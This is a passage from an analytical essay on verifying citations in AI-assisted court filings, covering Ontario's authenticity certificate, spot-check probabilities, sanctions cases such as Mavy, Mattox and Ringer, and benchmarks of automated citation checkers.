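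A judge can also require certification only from lawyers who have already filed defective work. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals let a party replace a defective brief, but required a special certification if the same attorney submitted the replacement. This approach adds no work for other lawyers, and a lawyer who has just been caught is likely to read the certification before signing it.

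### Ontario's certificate and *Ko v. Li*

Since 2024, Ontario has required a certificate in every factum, the written argument that a party files before a hearing. The lawyer, or someone she authorises, must state that they are satisfied every cited authority is authentic. A case is presumed authentic if it appears on CanLII, a free public database, or comes from a court's website or a commercial publisher. An honest lawyer therefore needs only a few minutes to look up the cases and sign. The rule also requires a page or paragraph number for each citation and, in electronic filings, a link to the published source.

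In May 2025 Justice Fred Myers clicked on the links in a factum by a Toronto lawyer, Jisuh Lee. One led to an unrelated commercial property dispute and another to an error page, according to extracts from his decision in *Ko v. Li* published by the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). Myers searched CanLII for the cases but could not find them. Lee's factum also lacked the certificate, though Myers did not mention this in his first decision. In his second, also reprinted by Sookman, he wrote that the rule's drafters had hoped to "bring home to all lawyers the need to check", and that Lee might have sidestepped this process by leaving the certificate out.

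Lee first told the court that her staff had prepared the factum. In September 2025 she admitted that she had prepared it alone, according to WeirFoulds' *The Saga of Ko v. Li* (2025). Myers referred her to the province's Attorney General that December for possible criminal contempt proceedings, according to Escott's *From hallucination to indictment* (2025).

In early 2026, Ontario judges issued decisions about two more factums without certificates. In *RSR Road Surface Recycling v Bonnechere Excavating et al* (2026), the factum quoted a Court of Appeal case, but opposing counsel could not find the quotation in it. During a short recess, Justice Jaye Hooper read another of the cited cases and found that it did not match the factum's account either. RSR's lawyer said he had used AI and confirmed that the cases existed, but had not read them. The factum had neither a certificate nor links to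 the specific passages. Hooper found that the lawyer had left both out deliberately, because he could not have certified the cases or located the paragraphs.

Her reasoning is convincing about the links, since nobody can link to a paragraph that does not exist, but less convincing about the certificate. The rule at that time required the lawyer to certify only that his cases were real, and he had confirmed that they were. He could probably have signed the certificate truthfully and still filed the invented quotation.

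In *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026), Myers found seven paragraphs with invented quotations from real, correctly cited cases. The citations had no paragraph numbers. The lawyer denied using AI and blamed carelessness and misreading. Myers could not understand how those could explain seven made-up quotations that all supported the argument.

Ontario has since closed part of this gap. Under the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026), in force since 1 September, the signer must also be satisfied that every quotation accurately reproduces the source. People without lawyers must sign too, and expert witnesses must certify the quotations in their reports. The lawyers in *RSR* and *Kapahi* could not honestly have signed this version. But the lawyer who cites *Orton* still could, because the case is real and her quotation is exact. The certificate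 doesn't cover mischaracterised authorities, although the province's practice direction on AI treats them as misuse, as Hull & Hull's *Artificial Intelligence and the Consolidated Civil Practice Directions* (2026) explains.

The certificate was missing in all three cases, so none of these lawyers signed a false one. This may be because lawyers who sign it do check their cases and so avoid trouble. It may also be because lawyers who don't read the cases they cite don't read the procedural rules. Court decisions can't distinguish between these explanations, because judges have little reason to write about accurate factums. The cases show that a factum without the certificate could get as far as a judge. If the court's filing system refused such documents, a careless lawyer would have to choose between checking the cases and signing a false statement.

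### Before and after a rule

A fair test of any of these rules would compare the share of defective filings before and after it took effect. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas provides a rough comparison. It already had a local rule on AI when it announced a revision for December 2025, after seeing "an increasing number" of filings containing unverified AI content, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The earlier rule did not stop the problem, but because AI use was growing at the same time, there might have been more bad filings without it. If AI-assisted filings double while a rule halves the share of errors that review misses, the number of bad filings stays the same.

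Florida now allows a better comparison. Some of its judicial circuits required AI certificates until 15 June 2026, when a single statewide rule took effect in every circuit, and others did not. A researcher could randomly sample filings from both groups, before and after that date, and look up every citation. If the local certificates had led people to check, bad citations should have risen in the circuits that had required them, relative to the others. Random samples would also include bad citations that no opponent or judge noticed.

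### Keeping prompts and research records

Besides labels, Judge Kang's standing order requires lawyers to keep records that would let them identify, if he asks, which parts of a filing an AI tool drafted. They must also be able to prove that they complied with the order as a whole, for instance by saving every prompt they gave to an outside AI tool. This second requirement appears in a passage on confidentiality, so its main purpose may be to show what client information the lawyer disclosed. EDRM (2026) quoted the order as still current in June 2026.

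Saving prompts takes little effort where the software keeps its own history, although the lawyer risks having to reveal her strategy if a judge asks for them. But the records show only what she asked the AI, and a careless lawyer can save every prompt without opening a case. Steven Schwartz's ChatGPT history in *Mata*, which included his question about whether an invented case was real, would have fully met a requirement to save prompts.

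Saved prompts are more useful once something has gone wrong. In *Kapahi*, Myers wrote that he could not investigate using computer metadata and online histories, and he left the question of AI use to the Law Society of Ontario. In *Ko v. Li*, he had at first accepted a false story about who wrote the factum. A saved prompt history might have settled both questions quickly, and a lawyer who knows that one exists has less reason to lie.

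A research log records the check itself. For each authority, it would list who opened it, when, and which paragraph supports the sentence in the brief, much as auditors keep working papers. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, recommends something similar: a copy of the primary source for every cited case, a check of quotations against it, and a documented sign-off by the supervisor. The log takes perhaps a minute per case for someone who already has the page open. Someone who never opened the case could invent the entry at the end of the day, unless the log must also quote the supporting sentence. Legal databases keep a history of the documents each user opens, which is harder to fake afterwards, but it also includes cases the user opened for only a few seconds.

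A reviewer's claim to have checked the work deserves little trust. Rovini describes a New York appeal, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, in which a lawyer said he had checked the papers, but they cited at least 23 fabricated cases across five filings. He submitted more than half of the fabricated cases after he knew about the problem. Any record of what he had opened would have been better evidence than his word.

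### Links to sources and copies of them

Unlike the other forms of proof, links and copies can be tested immediately by a reader. Myers discovered that something was wrong with Lee's factum in a few clicks, without having to wait for her explanation or trust her account of how she worked.

Links to the cited cases add little work for an honest lawyer if she copies each one when she opens the case to read it. If a brief cites 30 cases and each link takes half a minute to copy, the links add 15 minutes. This is easy in Canada because CanLII is free. Many American lawyers work in subscription databases, and an opponent without a subscription may not be able to follow their links. Attaching copies of the cited pages avoids the problem but makes the filing longer.

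A careless lawyer can still give the appearance of proof. Lee's factum had links, but they did not lead to the cases it named. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal Summaries (September 22–26, 2025)* (2025) describes a man who was not a lawyer but wanted to represent a company in Ontario, and who had supplied "notional hyperlinks" alongside fabricated citations. Copies of cases are also unreliable if they come from the wrong source. When the judge in *Mata* asked for copies, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written.

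Even respected databases can generate misleading links. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded the full text of the fake *Varghese* decision, which the judge in *Mata* had attached to his opinion as a warning. They added links to the citations inside it, and some led to other fake cases. The companies removed the text within days. Both databases have also occasionally linked a fake case name to a real decision with the same citation. So a working link does not prove that anyone has looked at the page it opens.

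Alberta's Court of Appeal requires a table of authorities with a link to each case, or a copy where no link is available, but lawyers can leave the links out, as they did with Ontario's certificate. *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts* (Cook, 2026) describes *Saroya v. Reddy*, in which a contractor drafted the factum with AI and the lawyer filed it without following this rule. Nearly half the cases in his table did not exist, and he would have found no links for them had he looked. The court ordered him to pay $17,550 in costs personally and cited the breach as a reason not to treat the episode as mere inadvertence.

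### Which proof requires opening the source

Applying each form to the *Orton* brief shows how much of the checking a lawyer must do in order to comply.

| Form of proof | Cost to an honest lawyer | How a careless one can comply | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature | None | Sign | Who is responsible |
| Disclosure of AI use | One sentence, and possible suspicion | Add the sentence | That she used AI |
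| Certificate of authenticity and exact quotations | Looking up each case and quotation | Sign falsely, or search for the words without reading around them | A statement that may be false |
| Saved prompts | Storage, and a risk to confidentiality | Let the software save them | What she asked the AI |
| Research log | About a minute per case | Invent the entries | Who says they opened what, and when |
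| Link to the exact paragraph, or a marked copy | Half a minute to a few minutes per case | Link to a passage she has not understood | The passage itself |

Requiring a link to the exact paragraph or a marked copy makes the lawyer do much of the check, because she has to find the passage before she can point to it. A research log does nearly as much if each entry must include the supporting sentence. With the other forms of proof, a tired lawyer can comply without doing the check.

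This advantage is weaker if an AI assistant produces the proof. An assistant connected to a case database can fetch the real *Orton*, link to the right paragraph and highlight the words "liable for the whole of the lost stock" before the lawyer has read anything. The court and the opponent can still read the passage in seconds, but the lawyer can again skip her own check. A rule could address this by requiring a named person to choose the passage and write next to it why it supports the brief. That person could ask the assistant to write the note too, but readers could still check it against the marked paragraph.

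Courts do not need to demand all of this in every filing. A judge could require exact links for every authority and let the lawyer keep the notes on file, to produce if a citation looks wrong.

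## Working out how much checking finds the errors

Links and marked passages make each citation quick to inspect, but a supervisor still has to decide how many to inspect. A busy supervisor may only spot-check the draft, inspecting a few citations and trusting the rest if those are correct. Whether that is enough depends on how many errors the draft contains, how she checks each citation she picks, and whether she wants to find out if the drafter is reliable or to file a brief with no errors.

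### Four stages of review in *Mavy*

*Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (US District Court for the District of Arizona, 2025) describes one firm's review process and lists every citation that went through it. Maren Bam owned the firm, which handled Social Security disability claims nationwide. She screened each new case for merit, and a paralegal then assigned the brief to a lawyer, in this case an outside contractor. A supervising attorney reviewed the draft and spot-checked its authorities. Bam then reviewed, edited and signed the brief, "relying in good faith" on the earlier stages. The firm had also sent the contractor a court's warning about AI and invented cases, and the contractor had confirmed receiving it.

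The supervising attorney did read the draft. She told Bam that the arguments were "great" but that the brief evaluated a medical opinion improperly and left part of the analysis undeveloped. Bam answered that the brief was late. They discussed it, and the firm filed the brief in May 2025.

The government's lawyers did not point out any fake case, but the magistrate judge looked up all 19 citations. She found that three of the cases did not exist and that only five to seven citations held up. Based on her comments, the citations fall roughly into the following groups.

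| What the judge found | Citations | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No such case | 3 | Looking up the case |
| Real case, but some or all of the quotation is invented | 5 | Searching the opinion for the words |
| Real case that does not support the claim | 4 | Reading the cited page |
| Wrong page number, or doubtful relevance | 2 | Reading the cited page closely |
| Sound, or near enough | 5 | None needed |

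In August 2025 the judge removed Bam from the case and struck the brief. An order in January 2026 vacated at least part of that ruling, so the August order is more useful for understanding how the errors got through than for deciding what penalty they warrant.

The judge thought it was apparent that the supervising attorney had not followed the firm's process and that Bam had not reviewed the citations. Whether the judge was right about the supervising attorney depends on what a spot-check involves.

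### The odds of a spot-check

Suppose the supervising attorney picked k of the 19 citations at random and looked up whether each case existed. She would miss all three fakes only if they were all among the 19 − k citations she left alone. The chance of that is

C(19 − k, 3) / C(19, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n. For k = 3 this is 560/969, or 58%. It falls below 5% only when she looks up at least 12 citations.

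The brief cited two of its cases three times each, so it had only 15 different cases. If she picks from a list of cases instead of citations, her odds improve a little. She would miss all three fakes 48% of the time with three lookups, and less than 5% of the time with nine.

An honest spot-check of whether the cited cases existed could therefore easily have found nothing. But if she had read three of the cited passages and compared them with the brief, she would have had far more errors to find. With 12 flawed citations out of 19, the chance of picking three sound ones is C(7, 3)/C(19, 3), or 3.6%. A reader who recognised only half of the flaws in the passages she checked would still have noticed at least one 69% of the time. So the judge was probably right, unless the firm's spot-check consisted of looking up case names.

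Finding one fake is much easier than finding all of them, as these odds for a 19-citation brief show.

| Citations looked up | Finds at least one of three fakes | Finds all three | Finds the fake if there is only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 6 | 70% | 2% | 32% |
| 12 | 96% | 23% | 63% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 47% | 79% |
| 18 | 100% | 84% | 95% |

A partner can learn from a sample that a drafter's work is bad. If she checks three citations and finds that one is fake, she knows within a few minutes that the draft needs a full check. But checking a sample leaves any errors in the rest of the document. If exactly one of a brief's 19 citations is fake, the chance of finding it by checking k of them is k/19, so a partner who checks three will miss it 84% of the time.

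The lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) confused these two uses of a sample. According to Charlotin's database, one lawyer used CoCounsel, other Westlaw tools and Google Gemini to outline a brief, colleagues at two firms worked the outline into the filing, and nobody verified it. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) records that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. The special master, whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, flagged two problems. The lawyers then filed a revised brief that still contained six AI errors. They should have treated the two flagged problems as a reason to doubt all 27 citations.

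Sampling is less likely to find the errors in a mostly accurate brief. In *LeTennier*, the New York appeal with 23 fake cases, the lawyer told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that this did not impress the judges. At that accuracy rate, a partner who spot-checked three citations would find nothing wrong 73% of the time (0.9³).

A longer record helps the partner judge the drafter, but only to a limited extent. Suppose she checks three random citations in each of 20 briefs and finds all 60 sound. If the error rate were 5%, she would see this result only about 5% of the time, so she can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But at an error rate of 5%, a brief with 19 citations has a 62% chance of containing at least one error. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, she would need to find about 300 sound citations in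 a row, and even at 1%, about one such brief in six would contain an error. Her evidence also goes out of date when the drafter switches to another AI tool.

### Picking the suspicious citations

A supervisor can choose which cases to check instead of picking at random. In *Mavy*, the three fakes were the only trial-court decisions in the brief, and each was cited only by docket number and Westlaw number, with no volume of printed reports. All 12 real cases came from federal appeals courts. A reviewer who looked up the three most obscure cases, rather than three she half remembered, would have found every fake.

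That pattern is easy to see in hindsight, and one brief is weak evidence. Still, language models are more accurate about famous cases than obscure ones, so it makes sense to check the obscure ones first. But that order would not have helped reviewers find the misrepresented authorities. The brief cited *Barrett v. Astrue*, a real appeals court decision, for holdings on obesity, fibromyalgia and disc disease, none of which the decision mentions.

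Checking every citation does not guarantee a clean brief either. After the judge's order, Bam told the court that she had conducted "a thorough review" and supplied a table of corrections. The table left out two invented quotations from *Revels v. Berryhill* and a claim that *Garrison v. Colvin* did not support, along with a wrong page number. She therefore caught at most nine of the 12 serious flaws (75%), even though she knew that the brief was bad and that a judge would soon decide her punishment.

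### When three layers protect no better than one

If one reviewer misses 25% of errors, three might seem to miss only 0.25³, or 1.6%. As with the five lawyers named on one brief, that holds only if their failures are independent. In general, the chance that all three miss an error is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did)

and the last two terms can be close to 1. Bam relied on the contractor and the supervising attorney. The supervising attorney knew that the contractor was experienced and that Bam would read the brief before signing. All of them were working on a late brief. Each had some reason to think the citations were someone else's job, so the firm's several stages may have amounted to no citation check at all.

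Reviewers would have caught more of the errors in *Mavy* by doing different tasks than by all doing the same one. If three reviewers had each checked perfectly whether the cited cases existed, they would all have found the same three fake cases and missed the other nine serious flaws. One reviewer checking whether the cases existed, a second searching for each quotation and a third reading each cited page would have found all 12 if they did their work well.

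Some errors are also harder for everyone to find. The people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues caught 82% of simple slips but only 31% of errors that took expertise to spot. If a document contains equal numbers of both kinds, one such reviewer misses 43.5% of the errors on average. Three reviewers would miss about 17%, because all three would miss about a third of the hard errors (0.69³) and almost none of the easy ones. Cubing the 43.5% average instead gives about 8%, which is too low. A fourth reviewer with the same training would help little with the errors that remain, whereas an expert in the subject might find most of them.

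Bam told the US District Court for the District of Arizona that her firm would now require writers to hand in research logs and require supervising attorneys to check every citation. The arithmetic supports replacing the spot-check with a full check. But the firm had not followed its earlier, easier rule, and the court said that review policies "are only effective if they are followed". A full check takes several more hours than a spot-check, so a lawyer with a late brief will be more tempted to skip it.

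### The verification-value paradox

Saving time is a main reason for drafting a brief with AI. The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj has described a "verification-value paradox", in which checking the output may consume the time that AI saves. A lawyer comes out ahead only if

D − d > n × t

where D is the time she needs to research and write the brief herself, d is the time she needs to produce a draft with AI, n is the number of citations, and t is the time to check each one. Suppose AI saves her five hours and each check takes 12 minutes. With 19 citations she spends 3.8 hours checking and gains a little over an hour. With 30 citations she spends six hours checking and would have been quicker without AI.

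Newer models tend to raise both n and t, because they cite more cases and less famous ones. When Liu and colleagues counted how often other decisions had cited the cases that ChatGPT produced, the median was over 500 for the GPT-3.5 models but as low as 105 for GPT-4o. A lawyer has probably read fewer of the cases that GPT-4o produced.

A reviewer has to open every cited case however accurate the model is, so a more accurate model does not shorten the checking. She would find about one false citation in every four cases at the 25% rate of the early GPT-3.5 models, but only one in 81 at GPT-4o's best rate of 1.23%. After 80 cases without an error, she will find it hard to open the next one with much suspicion.

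The paradox is weaker than it first looks, because D already includes reading the cases. A lawyer who writes a brief without AI has to find cases, read them and then write. If she checks an AI draft properly, she still reads about as many cases, but the AI has done much of the finding and writing. She should lose time only if the AI cites many more cases than she would have, or so many bad ones that she has to repeat the research. Full checking will add work for a lawyer who used to cite cases without reading them, but she already had a duty to the court to read them before AI existed.

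The objection also applies mainly to work with many sources. When an AI assistant suggests questions for a witness or shortens a letter, there is little to look up, and a lawyer can usually judge the result by reading it. For court filings, it would help to know how long lawyers take to check a citation and how much drafting time AI saves them. Both probably vary a lot between a routine benefits claim and a novel appeal.

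Even if AI saves each lawyer time, courts may have more to check. Liu and colleagues cite Chang's 2026 comparison with the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases its total consumption. Faster drafting may lead people to file more documents, and when they don't check the citations, their opponents and judges have to check them.

### Testing automated citation checkers

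Software could reduce the work each check takes. To measure how well it finds errors, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, early enough that AI had probably not written any of them, and planted errors in half. They invented references, swapped case names, changed page numbers, replaced a word or two in quotations and altered descriptions of what cases had held. They also added 300 descriptions of holdings written by language models, checked them by hand and found that only 42 were right.

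They then ran several models on 390 of these 1,300 items. In some runs, the model had search tools, including CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, and could take up to 30 steps per item. The researchers reported recall, the share of errors the checker flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real errors.

| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
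| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

With search tools, all but the smallest model found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. If a brief has one fake among 19 citations, a spot-check of three has a 16% chance of finding it. The software does far better because it can check every citation. GPT-5 also found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers.

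False alarms may be a bigger obstacle in practice. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contain an error, a far higher share than in most briefs. If each flag is treated as one citation, the results imply that GPT-5 wrongly flags about 40% of sound citations and Claude Code about 6%. In a brief with 100 citations and five errors, GPT-5 would find about four of the errors and raise 38 false alarms, while Claude Code would find three and raise six false alarms. A lawyer who has dismissed 30 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a correct flag too.

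Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database, which did not return 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Gemini flagged 87 of these (65.9%) as errors, apparently treating their absence as proof of fabrication. GPT-5 flagged 33 (25%), confirmed another 40 from other sources and left 33 undecided.

Liu and colleagues examined the nonexistent cases, mismatched names and altered quotations that GPT-5 missed. In 36.7% of these misses, the model had used up its 30 steps before it verified the citation. In another 30.6%, it had stopped early, overlooked part of the text or produced output in the wrong format. A lawyer who saw only the flags would not see these causes, and a citation without a flag might be one that the software never checked.

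These numbers come from short excerpts with a median of two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000. They expect both the wasted steps and the unreliability to get worse in long briefs. Newer models may do better, and a checker connected to a commercial database would have fewer gaps. But planted errors may differ from those that lawyers actually file, so a firm choosing a checker should also test it on some of the firm's own past mistakes.

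### Using one model to check another

In October 2026, Demir tested whether two cheap models could check each other. Besides the six text-generating models in his CaseHOLD test, he ran four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. When the right answer was "none of these", the decision models chose a holding in 30% to 61% of items, compared with 38% to 86% for the text-generating models.

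Jev, the most cautious model, also answered "none of these" in 26.2% of the items that did contain the right holding, whereas every text-generating model did so in fewer than 8%. Each such error would send a lawyer to look up a citation that was fine.

Demir then accepted an answer from the most accurate text-generating model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, only when a decision model chose the same option, and sent disagreements to a person. This halved the wrong citations. Every model he tested cost less than a dollar per 1,000 questions, so the main expense is the person's time. To compare policies, he added each policy's unnecessary reviews to k times its wrong citations, where k is the number of unnecessary reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. He tried values of 1, 5 and 10 because he knew of no real estimate for legal research. If k is 10, preventing one wrong citation justifies up to ten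 unnecessary reviews.

Both models agreed on half of the wrong citations, so those still got through. Models can share a mistake. For one passage citing *In re Bernal*, all six text-generating models chose the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models correctly chose none. A vote among the six would not have caught the error, so the second model needs to make different mistakes from the first.

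The test also gave the models only the passage that cites the case and a list of possible holdings, without the cited opinion. Agreement between two models shows that a holding seems to fit the passage. This can help reviewers decide which citations to read first, but it doesn't verify them, because neither model has compared the holding with the opinion.

### Keeping the software from becoming another approval

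According to Vaquill AI, the lawyer in *Noland* wrote drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran them through other AI platforms to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing, and the fabricated quotations stayed in. Running the extra platforms gave him nothing he could compare with a source, though it may have felt like careful work.

A narrow checker can also mislead lawyers when it works correctly. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer drafted two briefs with a legal research tool. The briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated the holdings of two cases, but every case they cited was real. Software that looks up case names would have passed both briefs, and a lawyer who saw "all citations verified" might reasonably have thought the software had checked the quotations too.

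A checker is more useful if it shows the passage it relied on and separately lists the citations it confirmed, those it flagged as wrong and those it could not check. The 33 citations GPT-5 left undecided were all genuine, but a fake one could also end up in that group, so somebody has to look up the undecided citations.

The lawyer's own reading matters just as much. If she opens only the citations the software flags, she will miss every error it misses. On Liu and colleagues' figures, that is 16% of errors with GPT-5 and 37% with Claude Code. The students in Skitka's study made the same kind of omission error when their aid failed to announce an event. If the lawyer also reads every citation and catches 75% of the errors on her own, the combined miss rate falls to about 4% with GPT-5 or 9% with Claude Code, provided that she is as likely to catch the errors the software misses as the ones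 it flags.

She has a better chance of that if she reads the cases before she runs the software, since a clean report would give her a reason to skim. The software can then look for whatever she overlooked. Liu and colleagues' checker found more than ten citation mistakes that human authors had left in the briefs from before 2022.

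## Setting up supervision inside a firm

A lawyer who reads every case before she runs the software will catch most errors, but her firm's managers need a way to know that she does this for every brief, including the late ones. A written policy may not be enough to give the "reasonable assurance" that Model Rule 5.1(a) calls for. If a managing partner sends a memo in January telling everyone to read what they cite, and hears of no trouble by June, she can't tell whether her lawyers followed the memo or their drafts just happened to be free of errors. If each brief reaches her with the supporting passages marked, she has evidence that somebody opened the cases.

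### *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*

*Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, shows what can happen with no measures in place. Four lawyers represented the plaintiffs, Suzanna and Roger Mattox. Harrison Howie drafted and signed the filings. T. Ryan Scott did neither but took part in hearings and discovery. Sach Oliver was the managing partner of the firm that had referred the case to Howie, and Gary Buckles was local counsel.

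Between 20 June and 27 July 2025, Howie filed 11 documents with bad citations. He had used ChatGPT "to make his writing more persuasive", and it changed his citations, which he did not check. Judge Jason Robertson counted 28 false or misleading citations, half of them to cases that do not exist. (His breakdown by filing adds up to 31.)

The defendants' lawyers reported on 29 July that they could not find several of the cases. Howie responded with a motion to correct "clerical and formatting errors". Robertson then reviewed the plaintiffs' filings himself and summoned all their lawyers. Oliver and Buckles missed the first hearing and had to attend a second. Buckles admitted that he had never reviewed the filings and had joined the case "as a favor".

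Robertson set out three factors for courts to consider in such cases. The first is whether a person checked every authority against a primary source before filing. The second is whether the lawyers promptly admitted and corrected the errors. The third is whether supervisors exercised oversight and the firm had safeguards, including "the institutional culture that permitted unverified authority to reach the docket". Under this factor, the lack of a policy counts against a firm. Oliver's firm stayed involved in discovery and strategy, but it had no AI policy for cases it referred to outside lawyers and apparently reviewed none of the filings.

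The judge fined Howie $3,000, Scott $2,000 and Oliver $1,000. He had considered fining Howie $10,000 to $15,000, but reduced all the fines because the lawyers eventually accepted responsibility. Buckles paid no fine but may not act as local counsel for out-of-state lawyers in that court for a year. All four received public reprimands. Howie's and Oliver's firms also had to split the other side's costs of $23,495.90 equally. Oliver's firm therefore owed almost 12 times his personal fine, which gives a firm's owners a much stronger reason to read what goes out in a case they have referred.

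A written policy might not have stopped Howie, because Robertson's guidelines already required lawyers to disclose AI use and certify their filings, and none of the 11 documents complied. A colleague's review would have been more likely to work. The first document alone cited six invented cases, so anyone who looked them up in June could have prevented the other ten defective filings.

### Firms that had policies

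Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm, had a policy, training and a second review, but the emergency motion it filed in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026 still contained errors. According to Legal Cheek, opposing lawyers in the case, Prince Global Holdings, found a nonexistent case, misdescribed authorities and misquotations of the Bankruptcy Code. Partner Andrew Dietderich apologised to the judge on 18 April and attributed some of the errors to AI. He wrote that lawyers had not followed the firm's "comprehensive policies and training requirements" and the second review had also failed, according to Mukunda (2026) in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*.

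The second reviewer probably did not look up the nonexistent case, because a search would have found nothing. The firm as a whole very likely knew the risk, since it advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI, as Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency Please Don't Sanction Us* (2026) points out. After the errors came to light, the firm rechecked its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it blamed on AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

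The firm in *Johnson v. Dunn*, the Alabama case that Judge Kang drew on in *Hill*, also had an AI policy. These failures show that a judge applying the third *Mattox* factor should ask for evidence that lawyers followed their firm's policy. They don't show that policies are useless, because a firm whose policy works has no reason to write a letter like Dietderich's.

### *Ringer v. Bank of America*

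McGuireWoods, a national firm with more than 1,000 lawyers, had a supervisor look at a brief but had nobody check its citations. Danny Patterson, a staff attorney who had been at the firm for two months, wrote the brief in July 2025 for Bank of America, in a case brought by Tiffany Ringer, who represented herself.

Patterson (2025) explained in *Defendant's Counsel's Response to Order to Show Cause* that he had collected case excerpts and his own notes in one working document, and later pasted some of his paraphrases into the brief as quotations. A more senior lawyer edited the draft, but mostly for style. Patterson had several deadlines and wanted to impress his new employer, so he did not check the citations or ask for help.

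Magistrate Judge Justin Anand found the errors himself. In his *Order and Non-Final Report and Recommendation on Issue of Attorney Discipline* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2025), he accepted that Patterson had not used AI and that the cases were real. He was surprised that such a large firm did not have staff checking citations, and ordered it to describe its procedures under oath. An ordinary citation check would have found these errors, which an AI policy would not have addressed.

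Anand also observed that people without lawyers are much less likely to notice an opponent's bad citations. A firm that cannot check every brief equally carefully should therefore take particular care when the opponent has no lawyer, though it may be tempted to check those briefs less because such cases are often routine. TCPAWorld's *I apologize to the Court on behalf of my firm* (2026), a hostile post by a lawyer at another firm, infers that McGuireWoods supervised its staff attorneys' "portfolio" work less closely.

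The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta lawyer stripped of cases, fined for sloppy work* (2026) describes a sworn declaration in which managing partner Tracy Walker denied any broad failure to train or supervise. The firm had found a pattern of similar errors in Patterson's work, and his supervisor had not verified the citations in the *Ringer* brief. The firm had thought Patterson experienced enough to work with "some independence". Walker said the firm had increased oversight of his team, and according to TCPAWorld he promised manual checks of all citations.

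Judge Sarah Geraghty of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia closed the matter on 30 December with her order in *Ringer v. Bank of America, N.A.* She fined Patterson $1,500 and was satisfied with the firm's new procedures. If he stayed on the case, a supervisor had to co-sign every paper, and an experienced paralegal or legal assistant had to check every citation.

In *Hill*, Judge Kang of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared Lenden Webb's remedies with those at McGuireWoods. Kang also described the *Ringer* order as one about fake AI citations, although Anand had accepted that Patterson used no AI. Kang ordered training, circulation of documents and a fine, whereas Judge Geraghty required a second person to check each citation before it reached her court. That check, done by a paralegal, is the more valuable part of Geraghty's order,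 because a supervisor can co-sign without reading the cases, as Nick Norris did in *Billups*.

### Separate penalties for the firm and its lawyers

New York's version of Rule 5.1 binds the firm itself as well as its managers. How much supervision it requires depends on the supervised lawyer's experience, the amount of work and the likelihood of ethical problems. Managers can also be responsible for a colleague's breach that they should have known about, while the ABA's model rule requires actual knowledge.

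In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, Justice Kevins (2026) applied this rule to Milber Makris Plousadis & Seiden, a firm defending an architect over the collapse of a house. Maria-Eleni Kiousenterlis, an associate who had joined the bar about a year earlier, filed a response that cited two nonexistent cases, included a fake quotation and misrepresented two real cases. She had copied much of it from another lawyer's brief in an unrelated case, where a judge had already criticised the fake citations. She denied using AI, but Kevins was not convinced.

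The firm pointed to the AI rules in its staff handbook and said it had given everyone more training on them. Kevins asked the associate's supervisor, Thomas Fleming, whether the rules had a gap, since they did not cover copying from a brief that somebody else had written with AI. Fleming conceded that this was possible. A rule requiring somebody to open every cited case would have covered such copying.

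Fleming also said that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff", although the firm had recently bought the AI version of Westlaw. Kevins concluded that Fleming could not properly supervise an associate who used it. That conclusion is fair for some parts of supervision, such as deciding which tasks to give the tool. But he did not need to understand AI to catch these errors, because an ordinary search would have shown him that two of the cases did not exist.

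Kevins found a second failure of supervision in the firm's response. Fleming and another senior lawyer had revised the associate's letter to the court, which apologised for "citation inaccuracies" but did not admit that cases were fake or that she had copied the brief.

Kevins fined the associate and Fleming $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the other side's legal costs. The firm also had to send the decision to its client. The associate had left by then, so her fine could not change how the firm reviews its work. The firm's partners can change that, and they have more reason to if the firm also has to pay.

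Federal rules also hold firms responsible for their lawyers' conduct, but judges do not always penalise the firm. Gordon Rees' *Response to Order to Show Cause* quotes the bankruptcy counterpart of Rule 11, under which a court must hold a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations "absent exceptional circumstances". In November 2025, an Alabama bankruptcy judge reprimanded Gordon Rees' former senior counsel over fake citations but did not sanction the firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025).

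### What *Ayinde* demanded of managers

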